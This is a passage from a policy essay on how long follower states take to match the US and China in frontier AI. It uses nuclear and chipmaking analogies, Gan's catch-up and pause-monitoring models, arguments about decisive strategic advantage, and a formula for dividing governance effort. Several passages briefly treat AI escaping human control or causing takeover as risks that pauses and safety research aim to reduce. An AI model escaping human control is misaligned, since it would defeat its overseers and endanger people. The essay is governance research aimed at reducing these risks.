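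- **South Korea** could get there in the early 2030s. LG's own figures put its best model about nine months behind, and Samsung and SK Hynix make memory for Nvidia. Its budget is the main limit.
- **The Gulf states** could also get there in the early 2030s, because they have money and energy. They would need American permission to import the chips.
- **Europe** would probably need until the mid-2030s. By 2031 it may have 5% of the world's computing power and the United States 69%, a fourteenfold gap, which implies a lag of over a year even if a single European developer controlled all of it.
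- **Japan** might take until the mid-2030s as well. It has a strong chip industry, but its AI developers are further behind than South Korea's.
- **India** seems unlikely to get there before the late 2030s. It has a great many engineers but much less computing power.

Any of these would weaken the case for concentrating on exactly two states, though how much would depend on who supplies the chips. If a Gulf state trained frontier models on chips it could import only with an American licence, Washington would still have considerable control over the programme, and work on American export policy would affect it. A European or Asian programme with its own supply of chips would create a more independent third power.

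### How long earlier followers took

Nuclear weapons are the obvious historical comparison. The table gives the dates of the first atomic test and the first test of a two-stage hydrogen bomb, a much more powerful weapon.

| State | Atomic bomb | Years after the United States | Hydrogen bomb | Years after the United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – | 1952 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 | 1955 | 3 |
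| Britain | 1952 | 7 | 1957 | 5 |
| France | 1960 | 15 | 1968 | 16 |
| China | 1964 | 19 | 1967 | 15 |

Five years after the first atomic test, one other state had tested a bomb. Two had done so after ten years, and four after twenty. On this record, a timeline of ten to fifteen years could easily be long enough for a new frontier state to appear. The order of states can also change. China tested its first atomic bomb four years after France did, but tested a hydrogen bomb a year before France.

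Some of these gaps reflect late starts more than slow work. China decided to build a bomb in 1955 and tested one nine years later. Followers also had help. Soviet spies stole American designs, British scientists worked on the American project, and the Soviet Union assisted China until 1959. Catching up on AI also differs because a bomb built to an old design can still destroy a city, while a state that matches last year's AI model still has to catch up with newer ones.

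The largest difference between nuclear weapons and AI is that anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them within hours, whereas every nuclear state needed its own reactors or enrichment plants, or a supplier willing to share the material. The dates when states acquired nuclear weapons therefore greatly overstate how long a state needs to obtain advanced AI. They are a better guide to how long a state needs to build it, because developers need chips much as weapons programs needed fissile material.

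In advanced chipmaking, followers fell further behind. VerWey's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* describes a 30-year race that left ASML as the only supplier of EUV machines. Its Japanese rivals, Nikon and Canon, never brought one to market, and by 2024 ASML also had 98.7% of the market for immersion DUV machines. The Chinese company SMEE was founded in 2002 to build DUV machines. It made a 90 nm prototype in 2011 but has sold almost no DUV machines since. TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018 and now makes 2 nm chips, while SMIC's most advanced large-scale production is still in the 7 nm class.

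ASML won partly because TSMC, Intel and Samsung invested in it during more than a decade of unprofitable development. Chipmakers also had little reason to buy a second-best machine, since it would produce fewer working chips. Many AI customers, however, will accept a slightly weaker model at a lower price. AI developers can also download some existing models or train new ones on their outputs, which is impossible with lithography machines. The comparison is therefore too pessimistic about followers in AI models, but it applies directly to chips, because China has to catch up in lithography itself.

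### Why time could widen the gap

The leaders will also use the extra years. Epoch AI noted in April that the American data-centre boom was already larger than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme at their peaks. Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, said the gap between American and Chinese AI might be "actually widening". Even with generous assumptions about Huawei's production, the Council on Foreign Relations found that its output would fall relative to Nvidia's, from 5% in 2025 to 2% in 2027.

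Controls could also tighten further. Analysts quoted in The Star's *How Nvidia CEO’s troubles, US midterms may tighten China chip curbs* (2026) expect the Democrats' gains in Congress to revive efforts to restrict China's access to advanced computing. One bill, the MATCH Act, would stop sales of the most advanced DUV machine that Chinese chipmakers can still import. Tighter controls can also affect trailing states, as November's licence requirements for Malaysia, Brazil and three others showed.

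The November restrictions will deprive China of a lot of computing power over the next few years. Kok and colleagues cite an estimate that overseas data centres supply about 30% of Chinese companies' AI computing power. Before the restrictions, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected that supply to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later. That increase would have been twice Huawei's output for 2026.

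Over ten years, the same restrictions could help Chinese suppliers. Chinese chipmakers used to avoid domestic lithography machines because ASML's were better, so domestic toolmakers lacked the users they needed to improve their machines. The restrictions give chipmakers a reason to buy domestic ones. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips, failed even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. If developers can't go back to Nvidia, they will have to help Huawei fix its software. TrendForce cites a Goldman Sachs forecast that spending on chipmaking equipment in China will rise from $44 billion this year to $61 billion in 2028. Export controls are therefore most valuable to the United States if transformative AI comes soon.

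### If progress slows down

American investment can't keep growing at its present rate for ten years. If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest training run after a decade would use almost ten million times as much compute as today's, and no company could pay for it. In most futures where transformative AI arrives late, growth will probably have slowed by then.

If everyone slows down equally, the lag between leader and followers gets longer. A follower with a tenth of the leader's effective compute is 11 months behind at today's growth rate, but would be 25 months behind if effective compute grew only threefold a year.

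Followers gain on the leader only if it slows down more than they do, perhaps because its investors lose patience or it runs short of electricity. If the leader's effective compute grew threefold a year and the follower's fivefold, a tenfold gap would close in ln 10 / ln(5/3) ≈ 4.5 years. Many states could benefit from such a slowdown, including some that could not catch up at today's pace.

Progress could also stall short of transformative AI until somebody has a new idea. Followers would catch up during the stall, so today's lags would be a poor guide to which state would be first after the breakthrough. This would weaken the case for concentrating on the United States and China more than the emergence of a single new frontier state would. The idea would still be more likely to come from one of those two countries than from anywhere else, because they would continue to have most of the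 researchers and most of the chips for testing it.

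## Whether a lead of months decides the outcome

If an American company builds transformative AI first, a Chinese company will probably need another eight to twelve months to do the same, and most other states a year or more. Premise 3 is that the leader can settle the outcome in that time. Nobody knows whether it can, because nobody has had such a lead before. Estimates of how long the lead must be range from about four months to three years. They are based on models of accelerating AI research and comparisons with older technologies.

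### Why the gap can grow while the lag stays the same

If AI speeds up AI research, the leader makes more progress each month than the month before. A follower that stays six months behind then falls further behind in ability each month.

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a scenario of this kind. The leader takes 18 months to get from an Automated Coder to TED-AI, which surpasses top human experts. The leader's compute doubles every six months, but four times the compute only doubles the speed of research. Better AI has a larger effect, making research ten times as fast by month 18 with the same compute. Together, these gains make the leader's research 28 times as fast as at the start.

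The table uses Gan's formula to show the progress of the leader and of a follower that stays exactly six months behind.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | −5.8% | 5.8 |
| 6 | 9.9% | 0% | 9.9 |
| 12 | 29.4% | 9.9% | 19.5 |
| 15 | 49.3% | 17.8% | 31.5 |
| 18 | 100% | 29.4% | 70.6 |

The leader needs 15 months to get about halfway and only three more to finish. By then the gap has grown twelvefold, although the lag is still six months.

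This result depends on the tenfold speed-up, which Gan assumes, and on the length of the period. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project's median forecasts of that length range from 9 to 18 months, but its 90th percentiles range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. If the period lasted ten years, a follower six months behind would see most of the leader's advances long before the end. The percentages measure research progress, so one cannot infer from a gap of 71 points who would win a war.

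### How long a follower takes to catch up

A real follower wouldn't stay exactly six months behind. In Gan's model, the follower advances by doing its own research and by copying the leader, and copying closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month.

Suppose the leader stops when it is ahead by G₀, and the follower's own research adds a fixed amount *a* each month. The gap G then shrinks at the rate

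dG/dt = −a − δG,

which gives

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

The follower draws level when G(t) = 0. The time this takes, called the catch-up time, is

T* = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a.

Here u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment the leader stops.

The catch-up time is longer than the original lead because copying gets slower as the gap closes. If the follower was keeping pace before the leader stopped, it was moving at a + δG₀ a month, so its lag was G₀/(a + δG₀) months. Dividing the catch-up time by this lag gives

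(1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u.

A six-month lead becomes a 12-month catch-up time when this ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Copying then accounts for 3.9/4.9, or 80%, of the follower's progress before the halt, and δ is about 13% a month. Six months after the leader stops, the follower has closed 69% of the gap. The other 31% takes another six months because the follower has less left to copy.

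The six and 12 months are assumptions from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead at about 4 to 8 months and gives a guess of about a year for China to catch up if the United States halted. The 18-month period is an example from the same essay. The share of progress that comes from copying follows from these guesses and changes a great deal as the lead varies within that 4-to-8-month range.

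| Lead when the leader stops | Catch-up time | u | Share of progress copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 12 months | 15.8 | 94% |
| 6 months | 12 months | 3.9 | 80% |
| 8 months | 12 months | 1.4 | 58% |

Gan's full model, in which both countries speed up over time, gives a share of 81%. In that model, the follower's own research is only as fast as the leader's would be with 1.7% of the leader's compute. China seems to have between a tenth and a seventh of American compute, so the follower in Gan's model probably depends too much on copying. Gan also gives results for followers that start six months behind but do more of their own research. Interpolating between those results gives roughly eight to nine months for a follower with a tenth to a seventh of the leader's compute to catch a halted leader.

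If nobody stops, the follower in Gan's full model gets slightly closer in time but falls much further behind in ability. In a numerical solution of the equations, the follower is about 35% of the way through the period when the leader finishes it, at a point the leader passed five months earlier.

A leader that pauses doesn't necessarily lose the race either. In one of Gan's scenarios, the leader pauses for 36 months and the follower overtakes it after 12. The leader then resumes and still finishes first, in month 39.6. Once the follower is in front, it has nothing left to copy, and its own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's would be at the same level. The leader can also stay ahead throughout by spending 0.85% of its compute on making its AI more capable, though it then takes 47 months to finish. If it spends only 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months.

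If China resembled Gan's follower, the United States would very likely reach TED-AI first unless it almost stopped. But premise 3 also requires that arriving first settles the outcome, and Gan has to make an assumption about whether it does. Gan notes that a country might use even a temporary lead before either side reached TED-AI, so being overtaken during a pause could matter more than who finished first.

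### The case that a short lead is enough

In 2014, Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as advantages large enough for "complete world domination", a definition quoted in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The simplest way to get one is for the leading project to jump from human-level AI to superintelligence before its rivals can respond.

Paul Christiano, commenting on Katja Grace's 2014 post about the idea, agreed that very fast changes could give the leader a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world. But he doubted that AI was exceptional in other respects. He pointed out that a team with a billion-dollar budget could become 10,000 times as productive and still produce only a modest fraction of the world's output.

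That calculation looks different now because the five largest American technology investors are spending about $140 billion each in 2026. One of them would need only a 70-fold increase to reach $10 trillion, which is ten thousand times a billion dollars.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the leader might not need a sudden jump. He claimed that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. Iron steamships, for example, had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes technology advance 10 to 100 times as fast as in the industrial revolution, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be worth as much as 30 years was then. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single AI project could gain a decisive advantage in such a world.

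On this reasoning, an eight-month lead is equivalent to a 30-year lead during the industrial revolution only if technology advances 45 times as fast as it did then. For a 12-month lead, it would have to advance 30 times as fast. At 10 times the speed, the American lead over China would be equivalent to seven to ten years. Great powers have often been that far apart in technology without one conquering the other.

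Kokotajlo also thought the leader could keep its lead. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, and he thought a company could rely on investors' money for years without selling its best ideas. But in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* he wrote that this part of his argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but they stay three seconds apart. If most new ideas are public, they act like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally, and the lead in seconds shrinks.

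In Gan's model, too, the follower gets closer in months while the gap in ability grows. Premise 3 therefore depends on whether time or ability decides who wins. When a reader raised this with Kokotajlo, he replied "Maybe" and said there was probably a better way to model it. Ability seems more important in a war fought on a particular day, because each side has to fight with what it has. Time matters more if the leader needs to build something first, such as an army of robots.

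The strongest military example is the Gulf War of 1991, cited in Situational Awareness' *the free world must prevail*. The American-led coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi ones, mainly because it had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft. The essay predicts that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. This seems plausible for a war between conventional forces, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to deter the coalition.

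### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might also become dominant without fighting anyone. Forethought, a research institute, considers what would happen if AI made economic growth speed up as an economy got bigger. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 60 and 40, and each follows

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t),

where Y₀ is its starting output and k is the same for both. By the time the larger economy has grown tenfold, to 600, the smaller one has grown only to 100. When the larger reaches 6,000, the smaller is at about 118, so the larger country's share has risen from 60% to 98%.

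Trade weakens this argument because countries that trade grow together. The United States has about a quarter of the world's output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. To avoid this, the United States would first need more than half of world output. Forethought thinks this is plausible because Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and a similar rise would bring the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

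Other countries might keep up by copying the leader's technology. They could buy products and take them apart, train their models on the leader's outputs, or let the leader's companies help them. For instance, German workers might use American AI to learn how to make robots in German factories, and Germany would then have the new robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading, most likely through export controls by the United States and its allies.

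A commenter on the LessWrong version of *could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks secrets would be much easier to keep once AI did the research. Few people, if any, would know anything worth leaking, and AI that was better at hacking could also defend itself better. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world with a head start of years, and maybe of months, if nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Secrecy would protect research methods better than products, because a company has to deliver its robots and chips to customers.

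### Factories and slow adoption

The leader's AI may be able to design a new weapon in a day, but people or robots still have to build it. Forethought estimates that after AGI, the world's stock of machines, buildings and other physical capital could double about once a year. If a leader started with a quarter of that capital and only its own capital grew, it would have to triple its stock to match everyone else's combined. At one doubling a year, that would take 19 months, longer than China's likely lag.

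A single company would have to grow even more. Forethought imagines one that starts with $1 trillion of capital and has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. Its capital would have to double every month, since nine doublings give $512 trillion. Forethought would bet against this happening immediately after AGI, but later added that such speeds seem more plausible if AI has first improved itself greatly through better software.

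New technologies also take time to spread through an economy. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained power mainly by putting general technologies to use across their economies. Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the stronger industrial power, which Ding attributes to its greater success in spreading new manufacturing methods. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to spread slowly too. They compare it to electric motors, which took decades to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the factories around them.

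If companies, hospitals and armies need five years to make good use of a new model, an eight-month lead in building it decides very little. A country that gets its own model eight months later could still finish adopting the technology first. This would favour countries with skilled workers and flexible institutions, including some that will never build a frontier model.

But AI companies and armed forces can probably adopt AI faster than a whole economy, so slow adoption is weaker evidence against a quick military advantage than against economic dominance. The historical cases also involve technologies that couldn't help with their own adoption.

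The estimates so far cover different ways of winning, and each implies a different decision period.

| What the leader needs | Length of lead | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| The equivalent of 30 years' lead, with progress 100 times as fast as in the industrial revolution | 4 months | Kokotajlo |
| The same, with progress 10 times as fast | 3 years | Kokotajlo |
| Superiority like the coalition's in the Gulf War | 1–3 years | Situational Awareness |
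| As much physical capital as everyone else combined, starting from a quarter | 19 months | Forethought's doubling time |

China would build transformative AI too late only in the four-month case, or just possibly if the lead needed were about a year. In the three-year cases, several other states might also build it in time. The argument for focusing on exactly two states is strongest if the decision period is one to two years. That is near the middle of these estimates, but none is precise enough to rule out the alternatives.

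### Nuclear weapons and sabotage

Even a large lead may not let a country dominate rivals that have nuclear weapons. The United States had a monopoly on atomic bombs for four years after 1945 and did not use it to take over the world. Readers of Grace's post disagreed about whether it could have. One thought attacks on Soviet cities might have worked. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and most of its industry to Germany. A third said a government facing even odds of world domination or destruction would probably not take the gamble.

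To overcome nuclear deterrence, the leader would have to find nearly all of a rival's missiles and submarines, or shoot down nearly everything they launched. AI might make this possible, but the leader would probably have to build and deploy many sensors and interceptors first. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes a "strategic monopoly", in which the leader has overcome its rivals' deterrents, from "subnuclear dominance", in which it is superior in everything short of nuclear war. Under subnuclear dominance, the leader could still badly damage its rivals' economies and computer networks, but they would keep some power to refuse its demands.

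Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to sabotage any project that seems close to giving one state control, rather than wait to see whether its lead is decisive. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* summarises the reasoning. Rivals have a reason to intervene either way, because the leader could threaten them if it keeps control of its superintelligence, and the AI could threaten everyone if it doesn't. They might begin with cyberattacks, and the threat of sabotage alone might be enough to stop the project.

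Sabotage would give followers more time to catch up. If an attack set the leader back four months, a rival that had been eight months behind would be only four months behind, provided that the leader didn't retaliate in kind. An attacker could affect the outcome without ever building a frontier model or transformative AI. Russia is far behind in AI, but it has skilled hackers, submarines that could cut undersea cables and thousands of nuclear warheads.

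The threat works only if rivals know when to carry it out. AI companies already use their best models for months before releasing them, and in Gan's scenario the leader gets from halfway to the end in three months. A rival that waited for clear evidence might have to discover the project, agree on a response and attack within that time. If it acted on weaker evidence, it could start a war over a project that was far from success. If copies of the model exist elsewhere, damaging a data centre only delays the leader.

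In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answer critics of the proposal, maintaining that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, though they think the standoff needs measures to make it stable. Their prediction about motives is convincing, but it is much less clear that rivals could act in time. China is the country most likely to have both the ability and the motive to interfere with an American project, which is another reason not to assume that a lead of eight to twelve months would exclude it.

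### What the leader does with its head start

A country that trails in AI can still cause a catastrophe with a weaker model, so even a leader certain to win any contest with other states could fail to protect its own population. For its lead to decide the outcome in this broader sense, the leader would also have to make the world safe from weaker models or stop others from using them.

The lag gives the leader time to prepare, because it can see dangerous abilities in its own model probably about six months before anyone can download a model that has them. For software, six months can be enough to find and fix many of the flaws that attackers would use, as long as users install the fixes. Defences against a new virus take longer, because somebody has to manufacture vaccines or protective equipment and install air filters. The leader may also have less warning than it expects. GLM-5.3 could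 build complete exploits only four months after Mythos Preview did.

Gan's model also includes the danger that AI fails catastrophically or escapes human control, and it gives some idea of how much the leader's use of its lead could matter. In the model, safety research makes later systems less dangerous, but AI becomes riskier as it gets more capable. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe for three choices by the leader, while the follower continues at full speed.

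| Leader's choice | If the danger ends when the first country finishes | If the follower carries on to the end |
|---|---|---|
| No pause | 80% | 99% |
| 12-month pause, with the spare compute serving customers | 71% | 96% |
| 12-month pause, with the spare compute going to safety research | 29% | 94% |

These probabilities start from an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe when a single country develops AI at full speed, so the differences between them are more informative than their absolute values. A year of safety research cuts the risk by nearly two-thirds if the leader's success makes the follower harmless, for example because the leader can defend everyone, but barely reduces it if the follower remains dangerous.

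In the second case, the follower's own precautions matter a great deal. Gan assumes that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader would at full speed. If it learned equally fast, the risk with a 12-month safety pause would fall from 94% to 62%. If it still learned at the slower rate but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would fall to 47%. A leader that cannot stop others from building dangerous AI therefore has a strong reason to share what it knows about AI safety.

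### Spending the lead on a slowdown

The AI Futures Project recommends that the leader use its lead to slow down near the most dangerous point. It argues that time is most valuable late in the period, when the risks are greatest and better AI can help with safety research. It also suggests that slowing down could eventually increase the American lead, because American companies would have more time to protect their models from theft and Chinese companies would have less new work to copy.

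Gan finds that a late slowdown can backfire if the follower keeps racing. A limit on monthly risk lowers the danger from the leader's own AI but raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%. Requiring companies to do research with older models raises the combined risk to 87%. In both cases, the follower nearly catches up when AI is already very capable, so two dangerous projects run at the same time. Spreading the slowdown over the whole period works better. If the leader puts 5% of its compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout, the combined risk falls to 41%.

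These figures are based on the assumption that the danger ends when the first country finishes. The AI Futures Project also proposes setting the risk limit with China's progress in mind and relaxing it if China speeds up, whereas Gan's limit is fixed. The disagreement is therefore partly about how quickly a government could notice its lead disappearing and respond.

Protecting secrets can give the leader more time. In Gan's model, halving the rate at which the follower copies lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, lengthens it to only 13.3. But Gan assumes that the follower depends mostly on copying, and chip controls would matter more for a follower that does more of its own research.

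A lead also gives both countries time to catch each other cheating if they agree to pause. Suppose both promise to stop improving their AI, but the follower secretly continues. The leader has until the follower catches up to discover this and start again. If the secret project begins when the pause does, catching up takes 12 months. That time shrinks as the pause goes on because both countries keep adding chips, even though their public models don't change. A secret project that begins a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months, and one that begins after two years needs 5.7.

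Gan uses game theory to work out how long such an agreement could last. Each country prefers a joint pause to a race, but would do best by advancing while the other waited. Monitoring discourages this because a country that gets caught ends up in a race. The less time there is to respond, the more monitoring the agreement needs, until the monitoring costs more than a country gains from the pause. In Gan's example, that happens when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, nearly 19 months into the pause. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to almost 32 months, while doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so these figures aren't predictions about a real treaty.

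Agreements are harder to reach when the follower is closer to catching up. A follower that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up, so in Gan's example no agreement could begin unless monitoring became cheaper. A smaller American lead would make it less likely that one side could dominate, but it would also leave both sides less time to discover a violation.

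Some preparation can begin before either country has transformative AI. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that Washington use its existing AI talks with China to draft joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify compliance. If inspectors and tested equipment were ready, governments could begin monitoring immediately instead of using part of an eight-month lead to set it up.

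## Dividing effort between frontier states and the rest

Premise 4 is that governance effort should go to the states that will determine the outcome. If those were certain to be the United States and China, all the effort should go there. Because the forecasts are uncertain, a small chance that other states will matter justifies some effort in them. Using the illustrative numbers below, trailing states should get about 14% of the total, almost entirely because transformative AI might arrive late.

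### A formula for the shares

The value of effort in a group of states, g, is a sum over possible arrival dates:

V_g = Σ P(t) × s_g(t) × m(t)

P(t) is the chance that transformative AI arrives at date t, s_g(t) is the chance that the group determines the outcome if AI arrives then, and m(t) is the share of today's work that has matured by that date.

The example has only two possible arrival dates, early and late. All the inputs are illustrative, although the 40% chance of a late arrival matches the earlier estimate for transformative AI not arriving by the end of 2032.

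| | Early arrival | Late arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 40% |
| Trailing states settle the outcome | 3% | 20% |
| Frontier states settle the outcome | 97% | 80% |
| Work that has matured | 30% | 90% |
| Value of effort in trailing states | 0.005 | 0.072 |
| Value of effort in frontier states | 0.175 | 0.288 |

Trailing states account for 0.077 of a total value of 0.540, or 14%. If the probability of early arrival is 90% instead of 60%, their share falls to 7%.

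These are also the best shares of effort if returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of effort in a group adds the same amount of value. Putting x_g units of effort into group g is then worth V_g ln x_g, and one more unit adds V_g / x_g. If an extra unit adds more in one group than in the other, moving effort there raises the total. The total is therefore highest when V_g / x_g is the same for both groups, which happens when effort is proportional to V_g.

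In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect returns like this. Suppose a field has many separate problems, some thousands of times harder than others, and the hard ones are no more valuable than the easy ones. There may then be about as many problems that take 10 to 100 days as there are that take 100 to 1,000, so the second batch takes ten times as much work for the same benefit. AI governance roughly fits this description, since persuading a ministry to hire a specialist is much easier than negotiating a treaty. But the approximation can fail when a field is just beginning, as work on transformative AI is in most trailing states. One person in each of a hundred capitals might achieve nothing, so the 14% would probably do more good if it were concentrated in a handful of countries.

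### What would change the answer

The 14% is a weighted average of 3% and 20%, the trailing states' chances of settling the outcome in early and late cases. The late cases get twice the weight of the early ones (0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, against 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18). Because the share is an average, even a forecast of very long timelines cannot raise it above 20% with these inputs. Trailing states would become the main target only if they were much more influential in late cases, or if effort there achieved much more.

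Scenarios in which AI arrives late account for 93% of the value of governance work in trailing states and 62% of its value in frontier states. The frontier states' share is this high because work that starts now has much longer to mature if AI arrives late. Someone who wants to prepare for a late arrival can therefore do much of that work in Washington or Beijing.

The table changes one input at a time.

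| Change | Trailing states' share |
|---|---|
| None | 14% |
| Early arrival has a probability of 90% | 7% |
| Trailing states settle 5% of late cases | 4% |
| Trailing states settle 40% of late cases | 28% |
| Trailing states settle 20% of early cases too | 20% |
| Work in trailing states is only 45% matured by a late arrival | 8% |
| Effort in frontier states achieves half as much | 25% |

An equal split would require trailing states to settle about 73% of late cases. Even the example's 20% may be generous. In an appendix to Forethought's note on short timelines, the philosopher Will MacAskill puts the chance that some country gains a decisive strategic advantage at 90% if AI research becomes fully automated by 2027, 75% if that happens by 2035 and 60% if it happens by 2045. If trailing states had a third of the influence whenever no country gained such an advantage, and none otherwise,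 their chances of settling the outcome would be about 3%, 8% and 13%. Using 10% for late cases in the example lowers their share of effort from 14% to 8%. MacAskill's numbers are rough guesses and the one-third share is an assumption, but they suggest that the example doesn't understate the case for trailing states.

MacAskill's estimates also imply that a late arrival would move at least as much effort to China as to trailing states. He gives China a 5% chance of beating the United States to AGI in the 2027 case, 20% in the 2035 case and 50% in the 2045 one. Under the example's weights, China would get about a seventh of the frontier states' portion if "late" means 2035, and a third if it means 2045.

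The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default. But it has modelled the returns of GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, as diminishing more slowly. If an extra unit of effort adds V_g / x_g^η, the best shares are proportional to V_g^(1/η). The trailing states' share is 14% with logarithmic returns (η = 1), less than 1% with the GiveWell figure of η = 0.375, and 29% with η = 2.

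Returns diminish slowly in programmes that can absorb a lot of money, such as handing out mosquito nets. AI governance has few experienced people, and officials have limited time for outside advice, so logarithmic returns seem a better guess. Still, if Washington and Beijing could absorb far more effort without returns falling much, there would be a good argument for concentrating almost entirely on them.

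### Strategies for before and after 2030

*AGI Timelines in Governance* recommends different strategies depending on whether AGI arrives before or after 2030. Campos and Ace posted it in December 2022 on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with limited resources. Each percentage below is their confidence that a strategy is more promising under one timeline than under the other.

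| AGI timeline | Strategy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2030 | Promote a security mindset in AI companies | 85% |
| Before 2030 | Recruit highly motivated young people and senior researchers | 80% |
| Before 2030 | Be wary of large-scale coordination | 80% |
| Before 2030 | Focus on how companies govern themselves | 75% |
| Before 2030 | Avoid publicising the risks of AGI | 60% |
| After 2030 | Build the wider community of people working on the problem | 90% |
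| After 2030 | Build an AI safety community in China | 80% |
| After 2030 | Coordinate with national governments | 65% |

The advice for early arrival is based on the view that a company already trying to build AGI would almost certainly get there first (85%), and that governments are too slow for national policy to have strong positive effects in time (70%). If AGI takes longer, more companies (90%) and some governments (80%) will probably have joined the race, and China is more likely to lead (85%).

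These percentages can't go into the formula. Misha Yagudin pointed out in a comment on the post that the probability of a strategy being better under one timeline is much less useful than an estimate of how much better it is. If there is an 80% chance that safety work in China is more valuable after 2030, it could still be slightly more valuable or ten times as valuable.

The post supports concentrating effort on companies more than on states. Another commenter, Haydn Belfield, expected governments to play a central part once anyone got near advanced AI, and events have since supported his view. *The World Must Decide How to Govern AI* (Görgen, 2026) describes an American executive order that took a frontier model off the world market in June and scheduled a process for reviewing new frontier models before their release to trusted partners. The order falls short of the strict controls on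 training that Campos had in mind, but it shows that Washington can act within months. This strengthens the case for working on American policy but adds little to the case for working in trailing states.

### Who should hedge

A reader called alexrjl objected that timelines are too uncertain for anyone to plan around a single date. Two people whose median forecasts differ by two years may differ by only a few percentage points on the chance of AGI by any given year. Campos agreed that large funders should consider the whole range of dates and fund some work that helps only if timelines are long, such as AI safety in China. But he thought that planning for every date was too demanding for a person or a small organisation, and that they should instead choose a year by which they want to have solved their part of the problem.

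Both views are compatible with the formula. A foundation can give 14% of its budget to trailing states, but a researcher can't usefully divide a career that way. The field can still reach the right division if different people specialise. At that division, an extra unit of effort is worth the same in both groups of states, so each person should work wherever they are unusually effective. A Brazilian official with good contacts at home would usually do more good in Brazil than as a newcomer in Washington.

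Someone can specialise and still take less likely arrival dates for transformative AI into account. In the newsletter Multiplier in 2026, Trevor Levin considers a person who could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective in each later year. If transformative AI were certain to arrive at the end of 2033, the degree would make no difference, because five years at 1.4 times the impact equals seven years at the ordinary rate. When Levin spreads the probability of arrival over many dates, the degree is slightly better. But starting work immediately is better if he also assumes that work before 2029 matters much more than later work.

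Forethought instead divides the work by people's roles and goals. Researchers and policymakers who already know the field and can start today should probably focus on scenarios where advanced AI arrives early if they want to prevent AI takeover, because skilled people will be scarcer than money. Funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035, since new organisations take time to grow and funders might be able to pay for AI labour by then. People trying to improve the world after advanced AI arrives, for example by preventing a few individuals from seizing power, should tentatively plan for arrival in ten years or more. This makes foundations better placed than most individuals to support trailing states.

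### Whether one has more influence over an early arrival

In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence over short or long timelines?*, Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether to favour plans for short timelines beyond what their probability justified. He suspected so, partly because fewer people would have worked on AI safety if advanced AI came soon. In the later discussion, he added that AI was more likely to arrive in Asia if it came late. He had far more influence in the West, because he knew people who knew the researchers at American companies and his ideas circulated in English.

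Another participant replied that one person's influence is such a small part of a country's that it could grow while the country's influence declined, just as a person's income can rise in a recession. Kokotajlo answered that his influence depended on short chains of acquaintances that led to American companies. This is a good reason for someone in his position to work on American AI, but people with contacts in Beijing, Delhi or Brussels could use the same reasoning to stay where they are.

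Levin tries to quantify this kind of advantage. He begins with AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI, which are later than Greenblatt's forecasts of AI's abilities. Levin then triples the weight of decisions before 2029 and cuts the weight of those after 2036 to a third.

| Period | Importance of decisions | After adjusting for influence |
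|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% |
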